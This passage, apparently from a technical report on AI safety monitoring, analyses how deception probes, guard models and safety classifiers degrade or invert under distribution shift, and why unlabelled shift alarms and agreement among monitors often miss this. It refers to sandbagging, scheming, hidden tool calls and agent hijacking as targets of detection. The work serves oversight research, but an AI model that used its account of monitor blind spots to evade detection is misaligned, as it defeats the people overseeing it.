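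The roleplaying data could have produced a much better probe. Yoo and Skapars searched for a small set of those 100 directions that would transfer well, using labelled sandbagging examples to choose the directions but only roleplaying examples to set the weights. With about 14 directions, the probe's AUROC on sandbagging was 0.832. A probe restricted to the directions the original relied on most transferred about as badly as the original, as one would expect if the original had put much of its weight on shortcuts.

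When they had a language model choose directions from descriptions of what each one seemed to encode, with no sandbagging data, the AUROC rose only to 0.662. The same method did much better on the insider-trading reports, raising AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881. These results come from one model and one training dataset, so the size of the gains may not carry over. Stacey and colleagues found a similar pattern, however. Their reliability probes often failed on new datasets, but linear probes trained on each dataset separately could still do well, so the relation between activations and correct answers had changed without disappearing.

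In the two-feature model, retraining can recover more performance when the shortcut's relation to harm has reversed than when the shortcut has stopped tracking harm, even though the inverted monitor has the worse AUROC before retraining. After a reversal, a new monitor can give the shortcut a weight of −2 and return to the pre-shift AUROC of 0.79. If the shortcut no longer tracks harm, the best a new monitor can do is ignore it, which gives an AUROC of 0.64.

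## Detecting without labels that the data has changed

Measuring a monitor's AUROC on new traffic requires labelled examples, which an operator rarely has when the traffic changes. Unlabelled traffic is plentiful, so the usual alarms compare it with a reference sample from a period when the monitor worked. Some compare whole batches, using either the monitor's scores or the embeddings from which they are computed (lists of numbers a model uses to represent text). Others score how unfamiliar each case is. All of these alarms detect differences from the reference sample, but those differences may be unrelated to how well the monitor ranks cases.

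### Comparing recent scores with old ones

The simplest alarm is a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the monitor's own scores. The operator freezes a reference sample and keeps a sliding window of the most recent scores. For every value z, the test compares the share of recent scores at or below z with the share of reference scores at or below z. Its statistic is the largest gap between the two:

D = max over z of |F_window(z) − F_reference(z)|.

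The gap responds to a change in the average, spread or shape of the scores. If an operator compares two samples of 100 scores once, D exceeds about 0.19 by chance alone in 5 percent of cases, so 0.19 would be the textbook threshold. But a sliding window repeats the comparison with every new score. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, point out that repeating a one-time test like this produces more false alarms, while the standard corrections for multiple tests make it too insensitive because they ignore the overlap between tests.

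In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) set the threshold by simulation instead. Leong ran 50 streams with no shift through the detector, recorded the largest D in each, and used the 97th percentile of those maxima as the threshold. This accounts for the overlap between windows, but the threshold depends on a few extreme streams and holds only for streams of about the same length.

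The experiment used two small safety classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and two guard models about a hundred times larger, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five shifted sets: paraphrased harmful prompts, harmful prompts in Singlish, long multi-turn texts, jailbreak prompts from public collections, and prompts with optimised suffixes. The four classifiers, five shifted sets, 20 random seeds and two window sizes made 800 combinations. A detection counted only if the alarm came after the shift and a matching stream without a shift set off no alarm. The detector succeeded in 694 combinations, or 86.8 percent. All 800 shifted streams eventually set off an alarm, so the other 106 combinations failed because the alarm came before the shift or the matching stream also set one off.

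With a window of 100, detection took 39.7 prompts on average, when about 40 percent of the window came from the shifted set. The delay depended on the combination of classifier and shift. Paraphrases took 28 prompts to detect from DeBERTa's scores and 86 from ShieldGemma's, while optimised suffixes took 37 from DeBERTa's and 28 from ShieldGemma's.

Leong cautions that the experiment tests whether the alarm detects changed scores, not lost accuracy. The shifted sets were mostly harmful and the reference was harmless, so an accurate classifier would set off the alarm by giving the harmful prompts high scores, while a failing one might not. In a separate test, Leong streamed altered versions of 22 harmful prompts, most of which DeBERTa wrongly scored as safe, and the alarm on DeBERTa's scores missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. The runs reused the same 22 prompts, so they amount to one example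 rather than 40, but of the kind of failure an operator would most want to catch.

The alarm also goes off more often when harmless traffic is more varied. When Leong replaced the uniform benign traffic with harmless prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and multi-turn chats, DeBERTa's false alarm rate rose from 4.3 to 23.4 percent. Resetting the threshold on the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6 percent. An operator therefore needs a reference sample as varied as real traffic, both for this alarm and for the monitor's own threshold.

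Small changes are harder to detect. In a simulation by Leong, the sliding-window test needed at least 20 percent of the traffic to be shifted before it detected the change 80 percent of the time. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, reached the same detection rate with only 4 percent shifted, though it took about 930 prompts. CUSUM may not be usable in practice, because on mixed benign traffic one run gave false alarms almost every time while another showed almost no increase in false alarms, and Leong didn't reconcile the two results.

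### Comparing embeddings

A change in the inputs need not show up in the scores. Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, looks for it in the embeddings. It starts from a similarity between two embeddings x and y, usually

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones. The scale σ is commonly the median distance between embeddings. The statistic is then

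MMD² = average k within the new sample + average k within the reference − 2 × average k between the two.

If both samples come from the same distribution, a new case is on average as similar to a reference case as to another new one, and the statistic is close to zero. To set the threshold, the operator pools the two samples, then reshuffles which embeddings count as new and recomputes the statistic, perhaps a thousand times. The threshold for a single test is the value that 5 percent of these results exceed.

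In Leong's tests, MMD detected all 120 shifted streams at the first full window of 100 prompts. This result isn't comparable with the 39.7 above, because these windows contained only shifted prompts. False alarm rates ranged from 0 to 10 percent across the four classifiers, with each rate estimated from only 30 windows.

Tests on embeddings have to search many dimensions. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) notes that this makes them exponentially harder than tests on a single number, and proposes testing a classifier's predictions instead. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared the options on image datasets and found that separate tests on a classifier's output probabilities worked best overall. They also warn that this compression can hide a shift, since very different inputs can produce the same output.

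Neither approach is good at detecting a change that affects a small share of the traffic. With 1,000 images, the best method of Rabanser and colleagues detected 84 percent of shifts that affected every image, but 54 percent of those that affected one image in ten. MMD has this weakness because its statistic is a squared distance between the averages of two distributions. If only 1 percent of cases change, the distance is a hundredth of what it would be if all of them changed, and its square is a ten-thousandth.

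### Limiting false alarms for as long as the test runs

A threshold set by simulation is valid only for streams of the simulated length. Betting tests control the chance of ever raising a false alarm, whatever the stream's length. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) explains these tests through a gambler who starts with one unit of wealth and bets that the scores have changed.

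Each new score gets a rank p, the share of reference scores that lie at or below it. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it averages 0.5. Before seeing the score, the gambler picks a stake η, positive to bet on higher scores and negative to bet on lower ones. The wealth is then multiplied by

1 + η × (p − 0.5).

With a stake of 0.5, a rank of 0.9 multiplies the wealth by 1.2, and a rank of 0.3 multiplies it by 0.9. Without a shift, no stake increases the wealth on average, and by Ville's inequality there is at most a 5 percent chance that the wealth ever reaches 20. An operator who sounds the alarm at 20 can therefore check after every score, even for years, and the chance of a false alarm stays within 5 percent. Seventeen ranks of 0.9 in a row would trigger the alarm.

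The calculation assumes that the operator knows the old distribution exactly. With a finite reference sample, the ranks may average slightly more or less than 0.5 even without a shift, and a gambler could grow rich on that error alone. Liu and colleagues follow earlier work in charging each bet a fee proportional to its size. A standard choice sets the fee per unit of stake, up to a scaling constant, at

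ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n),

where n is the number of reference scores and δ is the accepted chance that the reference sample is unusually misleading. For 1,000 scores and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.043. With both error allowances at 5 percent, the overall chance of a false alarm is at most 9.75 percent.

Because of the fee, a gambler who keeps betting through a long period before the shift loses money and has to win it back afterward. In simulations where the shift raised every score by one standard deviation, the earlier method's median delay was 24 observations if the shift came immediately and 216 if it came after 4,000 normal observations. Liu and colleagues instead divide the initial wealth among many gamblers who start at different times, so that some of it is still intact whenever the shift comes. After 4,000 to 8,000 normal observations, their method detected the shift two to five times faster than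 the earlier one.

These bets pay off only if the average rank moves away from 0.5 by more than the fee. If benign scores keep their average but double their standard deviation, a threshold that used to flag 5 percent of them will flag 21 percent. Their average rank is still 0.5, so the gambler wins nothing. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can detect this change, since the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions is 0.16. Such changes matter in practice because Shire and Kim had to include the change in spread to explain the false positive rates of probes after a model update.

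Despite their guarantee, betting tests can be slower than the sliding-window test to detect a change. When Leong gave both tests the same 500 reference scores, the mean delay was 35.7 prompts for the betting test and 27.5 for the sliding-window test.

### Scoring each case for unfamiliarity

Tests on batches show that the data has changed but don't identify the unusual cases. Out-of-distribution detectors score each case by how unusual it is, so an operator can send the highest-scoring cases for review.

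One such score is perplexity. A language model assigns each token a probability given the text before it, and

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p(token)),

so text that the model finds improbable gets a high value. Averaging can hide a short anomaly in a long text. Suppose that ordinary tokens have a negative log-probability of 2 and odd ones 10. Five odd tokens in a conversation of 500 raise the average only to 2.08, while a change of style that moves every token from 2 to 2.5 has six times the effect.

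Another is the Mahalanobis distance. The developer collects a model's activations on familiar cases and computes their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the activations vary in each direction. For a new case with activations x,

distance² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

Along any one direction, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations between the case and the mean. It can only detect differences that are present in the activations. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. The training task did not require features that distinguish dogs from cats, so the two overlapped in the network's activations.

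*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) compared detectors on 14 pairs of English datasets. Language-model scores such as perplexity were better than classifier confidence at detecting changes in the style or setting of a text, but worse at detecting texts from new categories. A new kind of harm in ordinary language is more like a new category than a change in style or setting, so perplexity alone may detect it poorly.

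### Adding unfamiliarity to a guard model

It is hard to test whether such detectors help a guard model. Developers train commercial guard models on huge safety datasets, so most known failures may not be new to them. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoided this problem by training their own guard models. Their benchmark, MOOD, has a training set of about 85,000 safe and unsafe conversations that leaves out seven types of failure, which serve as tests. In four of them the whole conversation is unfamiliar, and in the other three (scheming, extreme sycophancy and controlling the user) only the responses are.

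Feng and colleagues added the detectors' scores to the guard model's with a weight λ:

combined score = guard score + λ × unfamiliarity score.

They chose the largest λ that didn't reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, and set the threshold so that 1 percent of familiar safe conversations exceeded it. The table gives recall for a guard model built on Gemma 2 9B, alone and with both perplexity and Mahalanobis distance.

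| Test set | Guard model alone | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Deception about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Average | 38.8% | 45.7% |

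The average includes the familiar conversations. Over the seven new failures alone, recall rose from 31.3 to 39.2 percent. Almost all of the gain came from jailbreaks and the three sets with familiar prompts, while recall on insecure code and both kinds of tool deception stayed near zero. With the larger Gemma 2 27B, the average rose by only 0.4 points. Feng and colleagues suspect the gain was small because they trained that model with unsuitable settings.

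The 1 percent limit on false alarms applies only to familiar text. Feng and colleagues tested harmless but unfamiliar text by translating safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, adding perplexity raised the share to 10.9 percent, and adding Mahalanobis distance instead raised it to 98.4 percent. After they added 20 safe Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's reference data, the share fell to 7.6 percent, and average recall stayed at 44.8 percent. This fix needs few examples, but someone first has to find each new kind of text and check that it is harmless.

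The guard model's record on Swahili is weak evidence that it works in that language, because the benchmark has no harmful Swahili conversations. A guard model that scored everything in Swahili as safe would have done just as well.

### Why zero recall doesn't prove an inversion

The guard model flagged 0.0 percent of 1,998 conversations with insecure code. It would have flagged about 20 if their scores had been distributed like those of familiar safe conversations. The harmful conversations exceeded the threshold less often than safe ones, which looks like an inversion.

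But the threshold comes from ordinary chat, and MOOD has no matching set of secure code to serve as a benign comparison. A guard model might give all code low scores because its unsafe training examples contained little code, so low scores on insecure code don't show whether the model ranks it below secure code.

Suppose that scores for safe chats, secure code and insecure code each have a standard deviation of 1, and that safe chats average 0. The threshold is then 2.33. If insecure code averages −2, practically none of it crosses the threshold, and its AUROC against safe chats is 0.08. The AUROC that matters, against secure code, depends on the average score of secure code. If that average is −4, the AUROC is 0.92 and the guard model is miscalibrated for code. At −2, the AUROC is 0.50 and the model is degraded, and at −1, the AUROC is 0.24 and the model is inverted. Recall is the same in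 all three cases.

Recall at one threshold can't establish that a detector is inverted, even with a matching benign set. A detector can generally rank harmful prompts from a family above benign ones and still catch almost none of them at that threshold, as the jailbreak detector MTK did. To establish an inversion, an evaluator has to compare harmful and benign cases of the same kind over the whole range of scores.

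### Harmless alarms and silent failures

Some shifts set off an alarm even though the classifier works as well as before. Rabanser and colleagues trained an image classifier on objects photographed from one side and tested it on the same objects photographed from the other. Their tests detected the change, but accuracy didn't fall. The tests even detected a difference between the official training and test images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, whose sixes slant differently in the two sets. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) describes a shift in an income dataset in which the inputs changed substantially and the model's accuracy went up.

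*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises shift detectors for ignoring how much a shift affects performance. Podkopaev and Ramdas propose an alarm that goes off only when the error rate rises by more than a tolerated amount, but it needs true labels for at least some new cases.

The opposite problem is worse for safety monitors, because harmful cases are rare. In the running example, 1 percent of transcripts are harmful. However their scores change, they can't move the overall share of transcripts below any given score by more than one percentage point. When the monitor goes from intact to inverted, the mean harmful score falls from 2 to −1 and the benign scores stay the same, so the share of transcripts below a score x rises by

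0.01 × [Φ(x + 1) − Φ(x − 2)].

This is largest halfway between the two means, at x = 0.5, where it equals 0.01 × 0.866, or 0.0087. Even when the old distribution is known exactly, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5 percent level has a threshold of about 1.36/√n for n transcripts. Setting that equal to 0.0087 gives n ≈ 25,000. The table shows the same calculation for all three failures.

| Change from the intact monitor | Largest gap | Transcripts needed |
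|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated: every score falls by 1.5 | 0.54 | about 6 |
| Degraded: harmful scores fall to the benign average | 0.0068 | about 40,000 |
| Inverted: harmful scores fall below the benign average | 0.0087 | about 25,000 |

The test is thousands of times more sensitive to miscalibration, which a new threshold would repair, than to degradation or inversion, which damage the ranking. Of the 250 harmful transcripts among 25,000, the inverted monitor flags about one, while an intact monitor would have flagged about 160. If the operator has to estimate the old distribution from a sample of the same size, the test requires nearly 50,000 new transcripts.

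The short windows in Leong's experiment cannot detect such a change. One threshold there was 0.292, more than 30 times the gap. Running a betting test for longer doesn't solve the problem. The inversion moves the average rank by 0.0068, and with the fee described by Liu and colleagues, a constant bet doesn't become profitable until the reference sample has about 40,000 scores.

A larger sample also makes the test sensitive to trivial changes. If the average benign score drifted by a fiftieth of a standard deviation, it would produce about as large a gap as the inversion. Real traffic probably drifts by that much all the time, so a test that could detect the inversion would also keep raising alarms for other reasons.

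An alarm is therefore a reason to label a sample of the new traffic, but labelling may still be needed when there is no alarm. Collecting more unlabelled scores doesn't always help. The degraded monitor has the same distribution of scores, and not just the same number of alarms, as an intact monitor on traffic with no harmful users, so no test on the scores can tell the two apart, whatever the sample size. The next section proves that unlabelled data can't determine the direction of the ranking either.

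## What unlabelled data can say about the direction of the ranking

In the running example, the intact monitor's scores for the 10,000 transcripts have an AUROC of 0.92. In a hypothetical second world, the transcripts and scores are the same, but the highest-scoring transcript has swapped labels with the lowest-scoring one, the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on. There are still 100 harmful transcripts, but every pair of a harmful and a benign transcript is now in the opposite order, so the AUROC is 1 − 0.92 = 0.08.

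An operator who has only the inputs and scores has the same data in both worlds, so no calculation on that data, however much there is, can determine which world is real. A simpler argument would swap every label, harmful for benign. That also turns 0.92 into 0.08, but it makes 99 percent of the traffic harmful, a possibility an operator could reasonably dismiss. Swapping labels by rank keeps the prevalence at 1 percent, so knowing that harm is rare doesn't help the operator tell the two worlds apart.

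To learn the direction of the ranking, the operator needs either some labels or an assumption that connects labels to inputs. Judging a few transcripts counts as labelling, whether a person or another model does it.

### What an assumption about the shift buys

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove a more general limit for accuracy, the share of cases that a classifier gets right. Even with complete knowledge of the old labelled data and the new unlabelled inputs, we can't determine the accuracy of every classifier if two different relations between input and label both fit that knowledge. For example, a classifier could answer "benign" wherever the first relation gives a higher chance of harm than the second, and "harmful" wherever it gives a lower one. This classifier makes more errors if the first relation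 is true than if the second is.

A method can therefore estimate the accuracy of every classifier only if its assumptions allow just one relation between input and label. Anyone who knew that relation could also build the best possible classifier. The theorem doesn't settle whether estimating accuracy is easier for one particular monitor, about which the operator may know more. Focusing on one monitor doesn't make the direction of its ranking easier to determine, because labels can be traded by rank for any monitor whose AUROC differs from 0.5.

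Covariate shift (each input keeps its old chance of harm) and label shift (only the prevalence of harm changes) are two such assumptions. Under covariate shift, the operator can estimate the new error rate from the old labelled examples by weighting each one by how much more or less common such inputs have become. Under label shift, the weights depend only on the change in prevalence.

The two assumptions can lead to very different answers for the same data. Garg and colleagues show this for inputs drawn from two normal curves whose proportions change. The running example has that form if we treat the score as the whole input. Suppose the share of scores from the curve centred at 2 rises from 1 to 5 percent, with the rest coming from the curve centred at 0. The monitor then flags 794 of 10,000 transcripts.

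| Assumption | Harmful transcripts | Flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 500 | 319 | 181 |
| Covariate shift | about 162 | about 125 | about 37 |

The assumption in either row rules out an inverted monitor before the operator has looked at the data. Under label shift, the AUROC stays at 0.92, as in the earlier example. If instead the chance of harm at each score stays the same, and that chance rises with the score, harmful cases still tend to score higher than harmless ones.

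This can lead to a badly wrong conclusion. Under label shift, the operator can estimate the prevalence of harm from the share of transcripts that the monitor flags:

prevalence = (share flagged − 0.05) / (0.64 − 0.05),

where 0.05 and 0.64 are the old false positive rate and recall. The inverted monitor of the running example flags 4.95 percent. The estimate comes out slightly below zero, so the operator mistakes the monitor's failure for an end to harmful use.

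Covariate shift is a weaker assumption when applied to whole inputs rather than to scores, and reweighting the old labelled data under it can reveal some inversions. Suppose that 5 percent of the old labelled examples involved code, that the monitor ranked those backwards, and that new traffic is all code. Reweighting puts all the weight on the code examples and reveals the inversion. But this works only if the old labelled data includes every kind of input that now arrives, a condition that Garg and colleagues state. It also can't find an inversion caused by a shortcut whose relation to harm has changed, because the assumption is false in that case.

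### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Garg and colleagues also propose a practical method, average thresholded confidence, which works in three steps:

1. Run the classifier on old labelled examples and record its confidence in each answer.
2. Find the confidence level below which the share of examples equals the classifier's error rate. If it gets 10 percent wrong, this is the 10th percentile of confidence.
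3. On new data, take the share of cases below that level as the estimated error rate.

On new photographs collected to imitate ImageNet, a standard image dataset, the best version's estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 5.8 for the best earlier method. The average error was about 7 points on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled toxic or not, and between 7 and 18 points in tests where the new images showed subtypes of objects absent from training.

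The method uses no new labels, so its estimate is the same whatever the true labels of the new cases are. The two-feature monitor described earlier shows how far off the estimate can be. Suppose half the cases are harmful and the threshold lies halfway between the two classes' average scores in training. The monitor is right 71 percent of the time in training. When the shortcut's averages swap between the classes, the monitor's accuracy falls to 37 percent, but the confidence method estimates 68 percent. It estimates only a small loss because the scores lie only a little closer to the threshold than before.

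Garg and colleagues give a simple model in which the core feature is never wrong and their method estimates accuracy correctly even when a shortcut reverses completely. When the shortcut contradicts the core feature, the two partly cancel, confidence drops, and the method counts those cases as likely errors. But in the two-feature monitor the core feature is weak and noisy, so most cases with a reversed shortcut get about as much confidence as ordinary ones. Even in Garg and colleagues' model, the method overestimates accuracy if the core feature's range shrinks on the new data.

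Accuracy is also a poor measure of a safety monitor when harm is rare. In the running example, nearly all transcripts are benign, so the intact monitor is right on 94.7 percent of transcripts and the inverted monitor is still right on 94.1 percent. This 0.6-point difference is smaller than the method's average error in its best tests, so an operator could miss the inversion even if the method worked as intended.

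### Votes from several monitors

Agreement between classifiers may also be informative, since classifiers that agree are intuitively more likely to be correct. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) combines this intuition with logical constraints, such as that a case can't belong to two mutually exclusive categories, and reports estimates within a few percent of the true accuracy on four datasets. A simpler method trains two copies of a model with different random seeds and takes their rate of disagreement as the error rate. In Garg and colleagues' tests on CivilComments, its estimates were off by 17 points on average, and two copies that rely on the same shortcut will still agree when the shortcut reverses.

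Agreement is more informative if the monitors make their errors independently. To see how much more, write each monitor's vote as +1 for harmful and −1 for benign, and define its margin over chance as

m = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1 = recall − false positive rate.

The margin m is 0 for a monitor that guesses at random and negative for one that votes backwards. A monitor's average vote is 2 × recall − 1 on harmful cases and 2 × false positive rate − 1 on benign ones, so the two averages differ by 2m.

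Now suppose that, once the label is fixed, one monitor's errors carry no information about another's. Within each class, their votes then have zero covariance. Any overall covariance comes from both averages changing between the classes. If a share p of cases is harmful, it is

covariance = p(1 − p) × 2mᵢ × 2mⱼ = 4p(1 − p) × mᵢ × mⱼ.

With equal classes, the factor 4p(1 − p) is 1, and the covariance is simply the product of the margins.

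Take three monitors with balanced accuracies of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.30:

| Monitor | Balanced accuracy | Margin | Balanced accuracy if reversed | Margin if reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.20 | −0.6 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| C | 0.30 | −0.4 | 0.70 | 0.4 |

With equal classes, the covariance is 0.30 for A and B, −0.24 for A and C, and −0.20 for B and C. An operator can compute these covariances from unlabelled traffic and use them to work out the margins. The square of A's margin is 0.30 × (−0.24) / (−0.20) = 0.36, so A's margin is 0.6 or −0.6, and either value determines the margins of B and C.

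If all three monitors reverse, every margin changes sign but the product of any two margins stays the same. The operator can therefore learn that C ranks in the opposite direction to A and B, but not which direction is correct. If the operator assumes that most of the monitors beat chance, they will conclude that A and B are correct. If that assumption is false, they will switch off C, the only monitor that still works, and keep two inverted ones.

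The method comes from Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*. With many monitors, they use the leading eigenvector of a matrix to find the set of margins whose pairwise products best match all the covariances. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, extend the method to estimate each classifier's recall and false positive rate separately. They explicitly assume that more than half of the classifiers beat chance.

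### When one class is rarer

Jaffe and colleagues also use the votes of three classifiers at a time. Subtract each monitor's average vote, multiply the three results for each case, and average over cases. If errors are independent given the label, this equals

8p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) × m₁ × m₂ × m₃.

It is zero when the classes are the same size. Otherwise, its sign depends on the signs of the margins and on which class is larger. An operator who knows that harm is the minority can therefore recover the direction without assuming that most monitors work. This doesn't contradict the argument from trading labels by rank. The missing information comes from assuming that the monitors' errors are independent, and that trade would usually make them dependent.

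This relies heavily on an assumption when harm is rare. Suppose that 1 percent of transcripts are harmful and that A, B and C are each as accurate on harmful cases as on benign ones. The three-way average is then −0.0093, with a standard error of about 0.0067 for 10,000 transcripts. Nearly 50,000 transcripts are needed for the average to be three standard errors from zero.

More data doesn't help if the monitors share a few errors. At this prevalence, the covariances of C with A and B shrink to −0.0095 and −0.0079. If some phrase makes all three monitors flag the same benign 1 percent of traffic, those covariances rise to about 0.000 and 0.001 and no longer show that C is the reversed monitor. The shared false alarms are as common as harm, so agreement about the phrase can easily be mistaken for agreement about harm.

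Parisi and colleagues analyse a related case in which a group of classifiers, which they call a cartel, predicts some target other than the truth. They were considering deliberate manipulation, but the same mathematics applies to monitors that all measure transcript length. Such a group adds a second pattern to the covariances, and the method still works if the group is small enough. If most of the monitors measure length, the strongest pattern may reflect length instead of harm.

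A later extension, *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (2015), groups classifiers that share a hidden influence. The paper notes that its model is generally not identifiable, because different settings of the hidden variables can describe the same votes.

### Alarms that use only logic

Some conclusions require no assumption about independence. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes alarms that go off when no possible set of true labels would let every classifier meet a required accuracy.

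Suppose two monitors score the same 100 transcripts, and the operator requires each to catch more than half of the harmful ones and pass more than half of the benign ones. One monitor flags 10 transcripts and the other flags 60. If 20 or more transcripts are harmful, the first monitor catches at most half of them. If fewer than 20 are harmful, more than 80 are benign, and the second monitor passes fewer than half of those because it passes only 40 transcripts in total. At least one monitor therefore fails the requirement, whatever the labels are.

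Corrada-Emmanuel's example uses 25 comparisons between pairs of chatbot answers. Two graders, GPT-4 and a panel of researchers, marked each pair as a win for either answer or as a tie. The correct labels for the 25 pairs could be divided among these three options in 351 ways. In none of these could both graders be more than 46 percent correct on every label, so an alarm that required more than that would have sounded.

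Comparing only totals misses some contradictions. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes two judges whose totals match but who never give the same answer to the same question. Comparing their answers question by question would expose the disagreement. In the three-monitor example, with classes of equal size and each monitor equally accurate on both, A and C disagree on 62 percent of cases. One of them is wrong in each of those cases, so their accuracies can't both be above 69 percent.

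Such an alarm has no false positives, provided that a correct label exists for every case, and it remains valid when the classifiers' errors are correlated. But it can't identify which classifier is at fault, and it never goes off when the classifiers agree on wrong answers. Reversing A, B and C together doesn't change which cases they disagree on, so the alarm can't detect a shift that reverses all three, though it can detect one that reverses only one of them.

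### How independent monitors are in practice

Most evidence on shared errors comes from language models used as judges to grade or classify text. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.99 percent for independent judges of the same quality.

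A common summary converts n judges, whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The average correlation between Kohli's judges was 0.39, so nine of them provide about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, found a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Its 21 judge configurations provided about as much information as 2.6 independent judges.

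Using models from different companies may not make their errors much more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. The models were 92 percent accurate on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences, the correlation was 0.60. When a frontier model was paired with a much weaker open model, the correlation was only 0.07 on the general data, so mixing levels of capability may make errors more independent than mixing providers does.

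Shared errors make the covariance method overestimate accuracy. If the classes are equal in size, three monitors that each have a balanced accuracy of 0.90 and make independent errors have pairwise covariances of 0.64. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the covariances are 0.84, and the method estimates a balanced accuracy of 0.96.

These judge studies measure the mistakes that judges share under ordinary conditions, and they don't test whether several monitors can invert their rankings together. Operators should worry more about cases like the deception probes trained on the same set of roleplaying dialogues, which ranked sandbagging backwards on all five models. An operator who compared those probes' votes would probably have found that they agreed and, by assuming that most of them beat chance, would have arrived at favourable estimates. Luo and colleagues also found that several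 ways of reading one model's internals all ranked successful harmful requests below failed ones. The ensemble of guard models whose disagreement Feng and colleagues tested as a measure of unfamiliarity carries the same risk, because its members were trained on a common dataset.

Monitors with separate training sets can still learn the same shortcuts. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) took eight probes from earlier work and tested them on data where a likely shortcut conflicts with the truth. In one test, the model is told to give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, 13, is in round brackets, which breaks the instruction, while the false answer, 11, is in square brackets. A probe that treats following instructions as a sign of honesty will rank the false answer as more honest. In the second test, false answers are more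 probable than true ones, and in the third, the model plays a character who privately believes something false. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of the three tests.

They didn't necessarily fail the same one, so comparing their votes might still have exposed some of the failures. But Ying and colleagues found a case where separately trained probes failed together. Their probes for five kinds of truth, such as definitions, logic and facts about fiction, generally transferred well from one kind to another, but all did poorly on sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to match the user's belief. The probes lost the ranking rather than reversing it, but nobody could have predicted this from good agreement on the first five kinds.

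Labels can determine the direction of the ranking, which agreement can't. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 to 100 labelled examples with 1,000 unlabelled ones. In its theoretical analysis, the unlabelled scores locate the boundary between two groups of cases, and the labels determine which group is which. The method assumes that both sets of examples come from the same distribution, so the labels have to come from the new traffic. Labels from before the shift would only give the old direction.

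## Labelling a sample and deciding which failure has occurred

An operator who suspects a shift has to label some of the new traffic and measure the monitor on it. The operator first decides what counts as harmful, checks that the software works, and draws a sample. These steps come before the measurements because a mistake in one of them can look like any of the three failures. The operator then measures the monitor's ranking, its probabilities, and its error rates at the threshold in use.

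### Deciding what counts as harmful

Changing the definition of harm can change a detector's AUROC a lot even when every score stays the same. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested detectors that read an AI agent's record of tool calls for signs that planted instructions have taken it over. They trained the detectors on one benchmark, AgentDrift, and tested them on recorded runs from another, AgentDojo. The attack succeeded in 2,294 of the recorded runs and failed in 4,987, and 392 runs had no attack.

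Labellers need a rule for failed attempts, refused requests and borderline content before anyone looks at the scores, because the rule can change the result. In Abbasi and colleagues' tests, one detector, a logistic regression, had an AUROC of 0.473 (95 percent interval 0.427 to 0.512) when failed attacks were left out and 0.626 (0.574 to 0.670) when they were counted as benign. The detector tended to score failed attacks below ordinary runs, so adding them to the benign class made it look better. The rule can even change the direction of the ranking. Luo and colleagues' score ranked harmful requests above benign ones, but successful harmful requests below failed ones.

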